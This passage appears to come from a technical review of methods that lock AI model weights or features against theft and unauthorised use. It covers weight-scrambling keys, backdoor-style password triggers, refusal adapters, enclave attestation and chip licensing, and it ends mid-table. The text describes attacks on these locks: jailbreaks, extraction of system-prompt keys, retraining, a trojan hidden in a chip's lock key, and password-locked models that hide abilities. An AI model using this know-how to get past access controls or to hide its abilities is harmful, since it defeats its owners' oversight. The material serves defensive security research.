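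Their own lock, AdaLoc, removes the most influential part of the model and uses it as the key. In each layer, the owner ranks the neurons by the total size of their weights and picks the top 5%. The key is a list of positions and values:

key = {(i, vᵢ) for every selected weight i}

The owner locks the model by setting those weights to zero, and an authorised machine unlocks it by writing the values back. When updating the model, the owner trains only the weights in the key. The other 95% stay fixed, so training can't adapt them to work without the key, and the owner only has to send customers the new key.

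After being updated to CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of photographs, the model scored 88.88% with its key and 1.02% without it. Guessing would score 1%. On CIFAR-10, the model scored 91.26% with the key and 10.00% without it. Wang and colleagues also tested text classifiers. They used BERT, an early language model, to sort news stories into four groups, and it scored 87.2% with the key and 25.3% without it.

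Restricting updates to 5% of the model sometimes worsens the results. The paper describes them as comparable to those of ordinary training, which is true on most image datasets. But three text models trained to judge the sentiment of tweets scored 1.6 to 8.3 percentage points lower with restricted updates than with full training.

AdaLoc held up better against retraining than the passport layers did. An attacker with 20% of the data raised the locked model's accuracy to no more than 26.6% on CIFAR-10 and 28.3% on Fashion-MNIST. A thief could very likely do better by training a new network, so on this evidence the remaining 95% of the weights are worth little to someone who retrains them. But Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who exploits knowledge of how the lock chooses its weights, and anyone can locate the missing weights by looking for zeros. They also did not test an attack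 in which a thief trains the locked model to imitate a working copy's outputs, relying instead on analysis of an earlier lock.

The size of the key also matters, because a key too large for secure memory may have to sit in ordinary memory while the model runs, where an intruder can copy it. For a language model with eight billion weights, 5% would be 400 million numbers, or about 800 megabytes at two bytes each. Wang and colleagues say that protected programs typically have around 10 megabytes of secure memory on chips such as those with ARM's TrustZone. The paper gives no figures for how much the lock slows a model down.

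A stolen key also keeps working on the version it was made for. If a former customer has saved both the locked weights and the key, the owner can refuse to supply new keys but can't stop the old copy from working. These locks control who can start using a model. Revoking permission later requires something else, such as a key that never leaves a controlled chip.

### Disturbing the signals instead of the weights

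As a language model processes text, its layers pass along lists of numbers called hidden states. Two recent methods put the key there.

Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, scrambles the hidden state just before the model turns it into words. The scrambling rule, T, shuffles the order of the numbers, flips some of their signs and applies several reflections. None of these steps loses information, so someone with the right key can reverse them:

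- with the key, the model uses H × T⁻¹
- without it, the model uses H × T_pub

H is the hidden state, T⁻¹ reverses the scrambling and T_pub is a scrambling rule for unauthorised users. For each request, the server creates a new T from a secret and a one-time number, so a thief can't learn one rule and reuse it. Khan also trained the models to produce a fixed refusal marker when the prompt lacks a key, an example of locking a model with a password in the input.

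Khan tested K-OTG on Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 1.5 billion weights, using separate keys for general questions, coding and mathematics. On the Llama model, the right key unlocked useful answers to 93–96% of prompts, compared with 3–8% for a wrong key. Without a key, scores on summaries and maths problems fell to zero. Part of that result comes from an ordinary software check, because in normal use the program returns the refusal marker without running the model.

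The lock slowed both models by about 40%. It may also have reduced their ability. With the key, the Llama model solved 66.7% of a set of school maths problems, compared with 94.4% for the original. Khan used at most 20 problems, too few to judge the size of the loss.

The scrambling step is software attached to the model, and a thief who has copied the files can remove it, although Khan assumes that nobody can. Khan trained a small add-on to each model instead of changing its original weights, so the thief could delete the add-on too and be left with the original model. K-OTG can control access to a server whose software the developer trusts, but it gives a stolen file little protection.

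In SpanKey, the training changes the model itself. The owner keeps a secret matrix B, which is a short list of directions, and any mixture of those directions is a valid key:

k = αB and h′ = h × (1 + γ tanh(k))

The random numbers α choose the mixture, h is the hidden state, γ here sets how strongly the key disturbs it, and tanh limits the size of each change. A new α for each request gives a new key, and the model learns to work with all of these keys. By contrast, on average about 98% of a random key's strength points outside the valid directions when there are 16 secret directions in a hidden state of 768 numbers, the size used by the small language model GPT-2.

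That difference alone isn't enough, because a model can learn to ignore the key, which Yan calls "key absorption". When Yan trained an image network only on valid keys, it scored 90.4% with a right key and 90.1% with a wrong one. Yan fixed this by adding a "reject" answer and training the model to give it whenever the key was wrong. The image network then scored 90.3% with a right key and zero with a wrong one. A version of the language model Qwen2.5 with half a billion weights, judging film reviews, scored 94.5% with a right key and zero with a wrong one.

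Yan also locked GPT-2 as a text generator and measured its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 14.77 with a valid key and 38,358 with a wrong one. Guessing at random among the 50,257 words in GPT-2's vocabulary would give a perplexity of 50,257, so the model was almost useless with the wrong key. Yan describes the extra computation as negligible.

A thief without the key could still do better with weights locked by SpanKey than with no weights at all. Yan took a locked digit classifier, removed its reject answer and retrained it on 50 labelled pictures, about five per digit. Accuracy returned to 97.9%, compared with 64.8% for a new network trained on the same pictures. Retraining only the final layer worked just as well, because the lock had left the earlier layers' ability to recognise shapes intact. Yan does not claim that SpanKey is cryptographically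 secure.

### A shuffle that only the right chip can undo

Large language models are hard to lock by disturbing a few neurons, because they have so much redundancy. Li and colleagues cite research in which removing a quarter of the layers of a 13-billion-weight Llama model made it only slightly worse. When they applied HPNN's sign flips to language models and used a wrong key, performance usually dropped only a little.

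Their own method, LLA, uses the fact that language models tend to produce a few extremely large internal values, called outliers, and rely on them heavily. It finds the neurons that contribute most to the outliers in one block of the model and shuffles those neurons' outputs.

To see how the shuffle works, suppose three neurons output 5, 1 and 0, and the next layer multiplies them by 2, −3 and 4. The correct total is 10 − 3 + 0 = 7. The developer stores the multipliers in a different order, as 4, 2 and −3. A licensed chip uses the key to reorder the outputs to match, as 0, 5 and 1, which again gives 7. An ordinary chip leaves the outputs in their original order and gets 20 + 2 + 0 = 22.

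The full method adds a rotation, which mixes the neurons' outputs together. Leaving out an initial sorting step, the calculation is:

Y = σ(XU) × R × K × (KᵀRᵀD)

X is the block's input and Y is its output. U and D are the weights of the two layers, and σ is the simple function between them. K is the shuffle and R is the rotation. Kᵀ and Rᵀ undo them, and the developer builds both into the stored weights. The licensed chip supplies K, so the shuffle and rotation cancel out and the model works as before. Without the rotation, a thief could find the few neurons that matter most and restore only their order. The rotation spreads their influence, so the thief has to get much more of the shuffle right.

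Li and colleagues tested LLA on four language models with about four or eight billion weights. Wrong keys made all four unusable in every setup they tried. A 7,168-bit key, enough for 2,048 neurons in groups of 16, added less than 0.1% to the number of arithmetic operations. They designed the extra circuit for AI chips but ran these experiments on an ordinary graphics processor, so they calculated this increase and did not measure the delay on the intended hardware.

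They then attacked the lock by comparing its outputs with a working model's and gradually adjusting a guess at the shuffle. The attack put up to 86% of the protected neurons back in their original places when there were 256 of them, but no more than 38% when there were 8,192. A longer key did help against this attack, because the attacker was trying to find the key. A shuffle is also harder to recover in small steps than a set of sign flips, which the same kind of attack had sometimes recovered completely.

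Li and colleagues argue that retraining LLA with a wrong key could take more computation than training from scratch, but they did not test this. They also concede that an attacker with enough computing power might replace the whole locked block with a new one trained to imitate it. In one of the eight-billion-weight models, the two layers of that block hold about 134 million weights, less than 2% of the total. Replacing them could take far less computation than training the whole model again, though nobody has measured this.

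### Which locks have faced which attacks

| Lock | Models tested | Strongest reported attack | Cost of running it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPNN | Image classifiers; language models of 4–8 billion weights | Retraining to 78.53% on CIFAR-10; full key recovered from one language model | Described as minimal |
| Deep-Lock | Small image classifiers | Retraining, which stayed at chance | Insignificant on two models, higher on the third |
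| Passport layers | Image classifiers | Forgery reaching 92.11%, against 94.81% with the real passport | Not measured by Chen and colleagues |
| AdaLoc | Image and text classifiers | Retraining to 26.6% on CIFAR-10 | Not reported |
| K-OTG | Language models of 1.5 and 3 billion weights | None tested; removing the software step bypasses it | About 40% slower |
| SpanKey | Image classifiers; language models of up to 0.5 billion weights | Retraining to 97.9% on MNIST with 50 pictures | Described as negligible |
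| LLA | Language models of 4–8 billion weights | Up to 86% of neurons restored with a short key, 38% with a long one | Under 0.1% more operations |

All the retraining results in the table come from image classifiers, most of them tiny by current standards. The studies of language models show that a wrong key can ruin a model's output, but none measures the resources needed to retrain a locked model.

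Retraining a locked language model to work without its key could be harder or easier than doing the same to an image model. Retraining billions of weights takes far more computing power, but the thief may also have more data. The image experiments limited the thief to a fraction of the training data, while someone who steals a language model can use large amounts of public text and answers from the developer's own service. A state capable of stealing a leading model would probably have both the data and the computers. LLA is the most promising design for large language models, mainly because it adds little computation and its key can stay inside a chip. Independent researchers would still need to test it with a retraining attack before a developer could rely on it against such a state.

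### A trojan inside the lock

A lock can also create a new way to sabotage a system. Chip designers often send their plans to an outside factory, which could make and sell extra chips. To prevent this, some designers use logic locking, which adds circuits that work correctly only with a secret key. The designer enters the key after the factory has made the chips.

An attacker with one working chip can try to find the key by feeding the chip inputs and ruling out every key that would give a different output. Some designers counter this by making each wrong key cause errors on very few inputs, so each test rules out hardly any keys. In some designs with a k-bit key, a wrong key fails on only one input in 2^k. The drawback is that a chip with a wrong key can appear to work almost perfectly.

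*Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) shows how a dishonest factory could turn this into an attack by finding a wrong key whose errors fall on inputs it chooses. The factory trains the key as if it were a set of weights until the chip makes the desired mistakes. It doesn't need to change the AI model or have its training data. In the largest test, on a chip running the ResNeXt29 network, such a key reduced accuracy on the chosen class by 74% and on other inputs by an average of 1.7%. If a factory sold chips set up this way, a face-recognition lock that used one might mistake a particular intruder for an employee.

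An overall accuracy test could easily miss the problem because, with 100 equally common classes, those figures would lower average accuracy by only about 2.4 percentage points. Testing each class separately would reveal it, as would proof that the chip contains the designer's real key. LLA leaves less room for such an attack because it aims to make every wrong key do widespread damage. However, Li and colleagues tested random wrong keys, not keys an attacker had chosen to cause a particular mistake.

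## Can a model be trained to work only for users who present a credential?

An owner can train an ordinary network to look for a credential in its input, such as a password at the start of a prompt or a small pattern in the corner of a picture, and to answer properly only when the credential is present. This kind of lock leaves the model's arithmetic unchanged and needs no special chip or unlocking program. However, its reliability depends on what the model learned from its training examples, which is harder to inspect than a line of code that compares two passwords.

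### Turning a backdoor into a lock

The method adapts the backdoor, a form of sabotage in which an attacker trains a model to respond to a hidden trigger. For example, an attacker might add a yellow square to some pictures of stop signs in a model's training data and label them as speed limits. The finished model reads ordinary signs correctly but misreads any stop sign with a yellow square. To lock a model, the owner instead keeps the correct labels on training pictures that contain the trigger and gives wrong labels to the rest. The model then works only for people who can add the trigger.

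Ren, Wu and colleagues (2021) built an early lock of this kind, M-LOCK, in *Automatically Lock Your Neural Networks When You're Away*. They added a trigger, a small group of bright pixels, to half of the training pictures and tried three ways of mislabelling the other half: giving every picture the same label, moving each one to the next label in the list, and choosing labels at random. An ordinary network scored 89.76% on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The locked networks scored 89–90% with one of their triggers and 1–10% without it.

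The network trained on shifted labels had the lowest score without the trigger, 1.14%, but it was not the safest. Guessing would score 10%, so the network must have recognised the pictures to be wrong so consistently. If it calls nearly every cat a deer, a thief who notices the pattern can translate the answers back. Random labels avoid this problem, but they did not work well on a network that reads German traffic signs, which still read 46–49% of signs correctly without the trigger. Ren and colleagues write that all their locked networks misread more than 90% of signs without the trigger, but their own results contradict this.

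### Tying the trigger to one machine

Anyone who learns M-LOCK's pattern can use it. *Authority Backdoor* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving the trigger from the authorised user's hardware. Tiny manufacturing differences make each chip respond slightly differently to the same test, and a circuit called a physically unclonable function turns these differences into a fingerprint of the chip. The fingerprint determines a three-by-three-pixel pattern that the authorised machine adds to every picture. A thief who copies the weights to another machine doesn't have the pattern.

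An intruder who sees one authorised picture can copy the nine pixels, even though nobody can copy the chip. The experiments tested whether a network responds to the pattern, but not whether a chip can keep the pattern secret.

On CIFAR-10, a locked network was 94.13% accurate with the trigger and 6.02% accurate without it. Yang and colleagues simulated a thief who has the weights, knows that a trigger exists and searches for a pattern that restores accuracy. The search found one that raised accuracy above 90%.

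To prevent this, they added a technique called randomised smoothing. The owner trains the network on pictures with random noise added. To classify a picture, the machine makes many noisy copies and takes the most common answer. This allows a mathematical guarantee, or certificate, that the answer will stay the same for any change to the picture smaller than R:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise, p is a lower bound on the share of noisy copies that get the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution. If σ is 0.9 and p is 90%, R is about 1.15. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. When the network misclassifies an unauthorised picture, no forged trigger smaller than R can correct the answer.

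The certificate can't rule out a forged trigger as large as the genuine one, because the genuine trigger has to turn wrong answers into right ones and so must be at least as large as R for any picture it unlocks. The certificate also covers only changes to the picture, and a thief who has the model's weights can change the weights too. Yang and colleagues tested retraining separately and found that accuracy without the trigger stayed below 1%, but they gave the thief only 100 pictures.

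Smoothing defeated the search that had worked before. On CIFAR-10, the best pattern the search found gave 14.18% accuracy, about the same as using no trigger. But smoothing also reduced authorised users' accuracy from 94.13% to 78.48% on CIFAR-10, and from 98.55% to 62.75% on traffic signs. Yang and colleagues describe this as high utility, but the traffic-sign model would misread more than a third of signs even for authorised users.

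### Passwords for language models

The trigger for a language model can be a piece of text. Suppose the hospital adapts a model to its own notes through a developer's training service and accesses it with an API key. If the key leaks, a thief can query the hospital's model. *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025) adds a second secret by putting wake words, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!", at the start of each prompt.

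IdentityLock puts wake words in front of 90% of the training prompts and keeps the correct answers. It leaves the other 10% without wake words and replaces their answers with "Sorry, I don't know." The training data therefore contains no helpful answers to prompts without the wake words. The split is uneven because the model needs many examples to learn its real task but relatively few to learn to refuse.

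Su and colleagues locked six open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. In most tests, the locked open models answered fewer than 5% of questions without the wake words. GPT-4o mini answered 1% of multiple-choice questions but 19.45% of medical ones. With the wake words, most models did about as well as ordinarily trained versions, though one fell from 50.74% to 36.25% on a set of multiple-choice questions.

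Guessing the wake word was a bigger problem. When it was "Vivid", each of three synonyms unlocked the model for nearly every question, and one unrelated word unlocked it for a third of them. An invented name was safer, but one of three similar names still worked. A language model has learned to treat similar words similarly, so it may accept a near miss that an ordinary password checker, which compares characters, would reject. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), altered spellings and some wrong passwords also unlocked a password-locked model, and a filter that blocked the password did not prevent this.

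IdentityLock restricts the whole model. SudoLM, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SudoLM*, restricts only chosen subjects, so a hospital could let everyone ask general questions but require a key for medical ones. The key is ten random tokens in the system prompt, the set of instructions that comes before the user's message. For each training question, the model sees a detailed answer and a refusal. If the question is on a restricted subject, it learns to prefer the detailed answer when the key is present and the refusal when it isn't. For other subjects, it learns to prefer the answer. The training minimises this quantity:

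loss = −log sigmoid(β × [s(preferred) − s(rejected)]), where s(y) = log(P_new(y) / P_old(y))

P_old and P_new are the probabilities of response y before and during this training, β sets the strength of the effect, and the sigmoid function converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model favours the preferred response more than it did before training.

Liu and colleagues first restricted medical knowledge. A version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights correctly chose whether to answer or refuse 99.8% of the time. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, fell only from 65.2% to 63.9%.

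They then taught the models facts about 200 fictional authors and locked the facts about 20 of them. Llama 3 chose correctly whether to answer 94.75% of the time. A model with no lock would have scored only about four points lower, at 90.91%, because most of the questions were ones it should answer. Judging by the detailed figures, Llama 3 answered about 43 of the 400 restricted questions without the key, the smaller of two Llama 2 models about 69, and the larger about 5.

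Liu and colleagues concluded that only an exact match unlocks the model, because none of the wrong keys they tried worked. But they tried random strings and didn't test keys that closely resembled the correct one, which have unlocked other password-locked models.

### Leaked passwords, jailbreaks and retraining

A password trained into a model is hard to revoke. The owner has to retrain the model to change the password, and every user then needs the new one, whereas an online service can delete one user's password from a list. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that SudoLM has one fixed key and only two levels of access. Khan's separate keys for different roles allow finer control, but people with the same role still share a key.

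Shared passwords can also leak. *LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) warns that a paying customer can pass one on and that an attacker may be able to extract one from the model. A key in the system prompt is exposed if a user gets the model to repeat its instructions. IdentityLock's wake words, its second secret, may not help much if the hospital stores them in the same program as its API key, because an intruder who finds either will probably find both.

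Attackers can sometimes get past a password lock without the password by using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a model do something it has learned to refuse. He et al. trained their own password-locked models and attacked them with four automated methods. On a model whose mathematical ability was locked, the most effective method avoided a refusal in 95% of attempts.

Someone who has the weights can also unlock the model by retraining it on good answers to prompts that lack the password. The locked skill is still in the weights, so the retraining only has to make the model use it again. In 2024 Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, and found that retraining on a small number of examples restored the hidden abilities. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, consider this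 a structural weakness of any lock whose credential is part of the prompt, and propose a key that rearranges some of the weights instead.

### How Locket switches features off

Locket, which He and colleagues designed for companies that want to sell a model's features separately, has no password. An online service can already identify the account that sent a request, so it can decide which of the model's abilities that customer may use. For instance, the hospital might pay for summaries but not for mathematics or database queries.

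When a nurse starts a session, a program called the access-control module looks up which features the hospital has paid for and attaches a lock for each of the others. If the hospital has bought summarisation but not maths, the model will summarise the nurse's notes but refuse to solve an equation.

Each lock is an adapter, a set of numbers that the service adds to the model's weights. An adapter is about 1.6–1.7% of the model's size. Because the base model never changes, one copy can serve customers with different permissions. Attaching an adapter took about a second at the start of a session, and He and colleagues found no slowdown after that.

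The developer trains one adapter for each feature. Part of the training keeps the model's answers to general questions close to the originals. The rest pairs each question about the locked feature with a correct answer and a fixed refusal, and teaches the model to prefer the refusal.

To make the refusals harder to bypass, He and colleagues used latent adversarial training. The training program searches for the small change to the model's internal signals that is most likely to make it answer, then trains the adapter to refuse despite that change. A jailbreak also has to change those signals, so this training may prepare the model for prompts that nobody has written yet.

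Combining adapters creates another problem. Each one pushes the model towards refusing, and together they can push so hard that it replies "Sorry, sorry" to everything. Locket therefore limits the strength of the combined adapter in each layer of the model:

limit = τ × (strength of the strongest single adapter)

The strength of an adapter (its spectral norm) is the most it can stretch any signal passing through it. The developer chooses τ, which is at most 1, by experiment. Suppose three adapters have strengths of 2.0, 1.8 and 1.5, and τ is 0.8. The limit is then 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6. If the combined adapter has a strength of 4.0, the service multiplies all the adapter's numbers by 0.4 to reduce its strength to 1.6.

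He and colleagues compared this with eight existing ways of combining adapters. Seven made the model refuse nearly everything, including the features it was supposed to provide, and the eighth failed to lock the other features.

The method scales less well than "one adapter per feature" suggests, because He and colleagues chose a separate τ for each combination of locked features. Four features have 15 combinations, and ten have 1,023. He and colleagues also chose the τ values using 100 examples from each test set, so their results may be slightly better than they would be on new questions.

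### How well Locket worked

He and colleagues tested Locket on a mathematics model and a coding model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, each with about seven billion weights, and on the eight-billion-weight Llama 3. The four features were competition mathematics, database queries, summaries of conversations, and general knowledge as measured by MMLU. They compared Locket with their own version of a password lock, which they trained to refuse when the password was missing. These are the results for Llama 3 with mathematics locked:

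| | No lock | Password lock | Locket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (locked) | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| Database queries | 88% | 1% | 92% |
| Summaries | 32% | 26% | 34% |
| General knowledge | 67% | 6% | 64% |
| Success of the best attack on the lock | – | 93% | 5% |

The scores for queries and summaries measure how closely the words match a reference answer. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained no refusal phrase, even if the answer was wrong.

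Across the three models, Locket refused every request for a locked feature under normal use, with up to four features locked at once. The best attack on any feature succeeded no more than 5% of the time, compared with 68–97% for the password locks. This is strong evidence that Locket resists the four kinds of attack tested. He and colleagues expect that future attacks may do better, in which case a developer would have to retrain the adapters.

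He and colleagues also report that Locket reduced the performance of unlocked features by at most 7 percentage points, which can be a large relative loss. When they locked database queries and general knowledge on Llama 3, its mathematics score fell by a quarter, from 28% to 21%. They attribute such losses to overlap between features, since the general-knowledge exam includes mathematics questions. A hospital would probably face the same difficulty if it tried to lock medical advice without affecting summaries of medical notes.

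The password lock's poor scores on unlocked features may be due more to how He and colleagues trained it than to passwords in general. Their lock reduced Llama 3's general-knowledge score from 67% to 6%, while SudoLM lowered the same model's score on the same exam by less than two points. Locket's advantage in resisting jailbreaks is more convincing, although Liu and colleagues did not test SudoLM against such attacks.

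Locking worked less well when more features were locked. With six or seven locked, the DeepSeek mathematics model still scored up to 12% on some of the locked subjects. With seven locked, its score on philosophy, the only feature left unlocked, dropped from 49% to 34%. A version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights did better in a smaller test, where locking three features lowered its general-knowledge score from 81% to 75%.

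A simpler option would be a separate program that blocks requests for features the customer hasn't bought. He et al. object that a service would need to train filters for a huge number of feature combinations. But the service could train one filter per feature and switch on the ones it needed, much as Locket does with adapters. He et al. report no test of such filters, so it is unclear how much Locket improves on them.

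### Why the results apply only to black-box access

He and colleagues assumed that customers have only black-box access, and left out retraining because such access makes it impossible. They let the attacker practise on a copy of the locked model, but only to develop better prompts for the real service.

As with K-OTG, a thief with the files could remove the adapters and run the original model without retraining it. The developer could prevent this by permanently merging the adapters into the weights before storing them, but would then need a separate copy of the model for each set of permissions, and the thief could still try to train the refusals away. Locket can therefore control what a service's customers do, but it offers almost no protection after a theft.

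Some services also let customers retrain a model without giving them the weights. Su and colleagues used OpenAI's training service to lock GPT-4o mini, and a customer might use a similar service to weaken a lock. He and colleagues did not test whether such retraining weakens Locket's locks, so a company using Locket would need to withhold retraining from customers with locked features or check that the locks still work after retraining.

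Locket can also fail open inside the service. If a software fault stops an adapter from attaching, the customer gets the feature without paying. For a dangerous ability, such as finding software flaws, the service should fail closed by rejecting every request until it confirms that the right adapters are attached.

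## Can hardware refuse to run a model without permission?

Hardware can enforce permission through remote attestation, which lets a developer withhold a model's key from unapproved machines, or through a licence that a chip needs before it will compute anything. Cloud companies already rent out processors that support attestation, but licensing for AI chips exists mainly in proposals.

### Releasing weights to a verified machine

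Suppose the hospital wants to run the summarising model on its own server, so that patients' notes never leave the building. The developer is willing to supply the weights but doesn't want the hospital's administrators, or an intruder using their accounts, to copy them. The two agree on a server whose processor has a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area that the machine's own operator is not meant to read or alter. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on its own key server. Starting the model then takes six steps:

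1. Secure boot: the processor checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware, the low-level code that controls the chip. It does this with a public key built into the hardware, and it won't start if the signature is wrong.
2. Measurement: before a program starts in the TEE, the processor computes the program's hash and stores it where the operator can't change it.
3. Attestation: the key server sends a one-time number. The TEE creates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one. The processor then signs a report containing the hash, the one-time number and the new public key.
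4. Checking: the key server confirms that a genuine processor signed the report, that the number is the one it just sent, that the firmware is current and that the hash belongs to software the developer has approved.
5. Key release: the key server encrypts the weights' key with the public key from the report and sends it.
6. Decryption: the TEE recovers the key, decrypts the weights in protected memory and runs the model.

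If an administrator adds a line to the program to save a copy of the weights, the program's hash changes and the key server won't release the key. She can't reuse yesterday's valid report, because it doesn't contain the number the server issued for this request. She can intercept the encrypted key, but only the TEE can decrypt it.

The server's attestation report shows which program is running, but not whether that program is secure. If the approved software has a flaw that leaks memory, the server will pass every check and still leak the weights. The developer can remove the flawed version from the approved list, but a server that already has the key can keep running that version until it has to request the key again.

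Withholding a key also protects only the model it unlocks. In *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out that a TEE can help show how someone used a machine but can't stop them from running different software on it. The hospital could still load any other model it had a readable copy of.

### A custodian who stays in contact

Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute* describes a working prototype of this arrangement, called AIGovTool. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit organisation that tries to reduce extreme risks from AI. In the prototype, a custodian owns the model and a borrower runs it without being trusted with the weights.

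The custodian ships the borrower a server that has an Intel SGX enclave, one kind of TEE, but no model on it. When the borrower switches it on, the enclave sends an attestation report to the custodian's server. The two machines establish an encryption key, and the custodian sends the model over the encrypted connection. The borrower therefore never has a readable file to copy.

The custodian also limits how many queries the borrower can make. Before running each one, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the borrower has some left. The custodian can switch the model off by shutting down this server, because the enclave rejects any request the server hasn't approved.

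Mithril Security demonstrated both the query limit and the off-switch on COVIDNet, a model for detecting Covid-19 in chest X-rays, but did not report any attempt to defeat them. The prototype ran on an ordinary processor, whereas large language models need accelerators, and Mithril Security no longer maintains BlindAI, the software it was built on. The demonstration is good evidence that the sequence works when everyone follows the rules, but it gives little evidence of whether the controls would stop a borrower who breaks them.

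Asking permission before every query makes revocation immediate, but any break in the connection stops the model just as quickly.

### How long a licence should last

An expiring licence gives up some of that speed in return for reliability. Suppose the developer gives the hospital's server a 24-hour licence, and the server requests a new one every 6 hours. Each renewal resets the 24 hours, and the program in the TEE erases the key to the weights if the licence expires.

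Suppose a server renews its 24-hour licence at 06:00 on Monday and the developer revokes its permission a minute later. The developer refuses the server's next renewal request at 12:00, but the old licence is still valid, so the model can run until 06:00 on Tuesday, almost 24 hours after the revocation.

Now suppose the hospital has done nothing wrong, but the developer's licence server breaks down at 11:59 on Monday, just before the next renewal. That is the worst moment for the hospital, and its licence still has 18 hours to run. If the breakdown had come just after a renewal, the hospital would have had nearly 24. In general, for a licence of length L that the machine renews every R hours:

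longest run after revocation = L

outage an honest machine is sure to survive = L − R

| Licence length | Renewed every | Longest run after revocation | Outage survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 50 minutes |
| 24 hours | 6 hours | 24 hours | 18 hours |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 24 hours | 23 hours |
| 7 days | 1 day | 7 days | 6 days |

Renewing a licence more often helps the honest hospital but does not speed up revocation. Only a shorter licence does, and it also shortens the longest outage the hospital can get through without losing the model. The developer has to decide whether losing service or revoking access too slowly would be worse. A licence of several days makes sense for a model that summarises notes, because losing service is probably the greater harm, but even an hour may be too long for a model that can break into computer networks.

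The developer can stop connected servers sooner if the program also shuts down when it requests a renewal and receives a signed stop order. A connected server then stops within 6 hours, and only a disconnected one runs for the full 24. The developer can also require a new attestation report with each request, so that a server whose software has changed won't get another licence.

All of this depends on a clock that the owner can't turn back. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists clocks, secure power sources and counters that only go up among the components of such systems. Without the counter, an owner might save the machine's state and repeatedly restore it to keep using an expired permission.

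### Signed code and weight enclaves

Large models run mostly on accelerators, so the protection has to extend beyond the main processor. In current machines, an accelerator's security depends partly on its host, the computer that sends it work. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a TEE in the host's processor to isolate their memory and verify code. An intruder who defeats the host's TEE could therefore defeat the accelerator's protection too.

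The SL5 draft would make the accelerator protect itself. The manufacturer would give each accelerator an identity key, stored where the host can't read it. The accelerator would block the host's access to part of its memory before decrypting anything there, and encrypt the results before restoring access. It would also encrypt data it sends to other accelerators, so that someone tapping the cables couldn't read it.

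The draft's rule on signed code would require an accelerator to check a signature on everything it runs, from firmware down to the small programs that each carry out one step of the model's arithmetic. An intruder who controls the host could still run approved programs in an unapproved order. For example, a program that copies a block of numbers and another that sends out results might each be harmless alone, but together they could send out the model's weights.

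Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent this. The firmware could check that the steps run in an approved order, as in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design. Or the laboratory could combine many steps into a few large programs and verify that these can't leak data, separately or together. The second option wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but it might make the laboratory's own software more complicated.

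The accelerators would sit in weight enclaves, the only places where staff could run or train the most sensitive models. A weight enclave is an isolated network inside one building, unlike Mithril Security's enclave, which is an area inside one processor. It would run only necessary software, all of it tested and signed. Its outgoing connection would be capped, and any transfer too large for it would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

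Buyers would also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. The aim is for laboratories to be able to meet this standard by 2028 or 2029. Hardware security features take years to develop, so one of the draft's open questions is whether suitable accelerators will be on sale by then.

### What physical access changes

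Trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly protect against software attacks. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that Nvidia, for example, did not claim its TEE could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

An attacker can defeat secure boot on some chips by disturbing the power supply at the instant the chip checks a signature, so that it accepts firmware it should reject. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check and comparing the results. An attacker with laboratory equipment might also read keys from the wires and circuits that carry them. Researchers sometimes find serious flaws in trusted execution environments (TEEs) that attackers can exploit with software alone, without physical access.

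The most damaging theft would be of the private key that signs attestation reports. A thief with this key from one genuine processor could forge a report that an unprotected computer was running approved software inside a TEE. The developer's key server would accept the report and release the key that decrypts the weights. The developer could stop trusting that processor only after learning of the theft, and by then the thief would have a readable copy of the model.

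Because a thief needs to succeed only once to steal a model, the SL5 draft does not rely on the TEE alone. It also calls for guarded buildings and for tamper protection around every part of the accelerator that handles unencrypted data. This protection might erase secrets when it detects an attack. The guards help a laboratory that owns the machines, but they don't help a developer whose model is in the hospital's server room if the developer distrusts the hospital.

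### Licensing the chip itself

Licensing each chip would control computing power rather than a particular model. A chip that needs a licence to operate would run nothing once the licence ended, whereas LLA's keyed chips still run unlocked models without a key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a simple version called offline licensing. The chip needs no connection to the regulator, because its owner can request licences by email and load them by hand.

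Each licence is a small file signed by the regulator. It names one chip, has a unique serial number and allows a fixed number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. When the chip starts, it looks for a licence that names it, carries a valid signature and has a higher serial number than any it has used before. It records that serial number in protected memory and adds the cycles to its allowance, which falls as the chip runs. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and resumes only if it finds another valid licence.

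Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. At two billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of a modern AI chip, it would last 500,000 seconds, or nearly six days. The owner loses any unused cycles if the chip is switched off.

Counting cycles avoids relying on a clock that the owner can turn back. But a licence without a date doesn't expire if it goes unused, so an owner could save licences up. With ten saved for each chip, a data centre could keep running for 58 days after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed proof that a chip has used its earlier licences before they grant more.

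| Attack on the licence | Petrie's defence | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Installing older firmware that has no licence check | A counter that blocks earlier versions | A flaw in a permitted version stays usable on chips that nobody updates |
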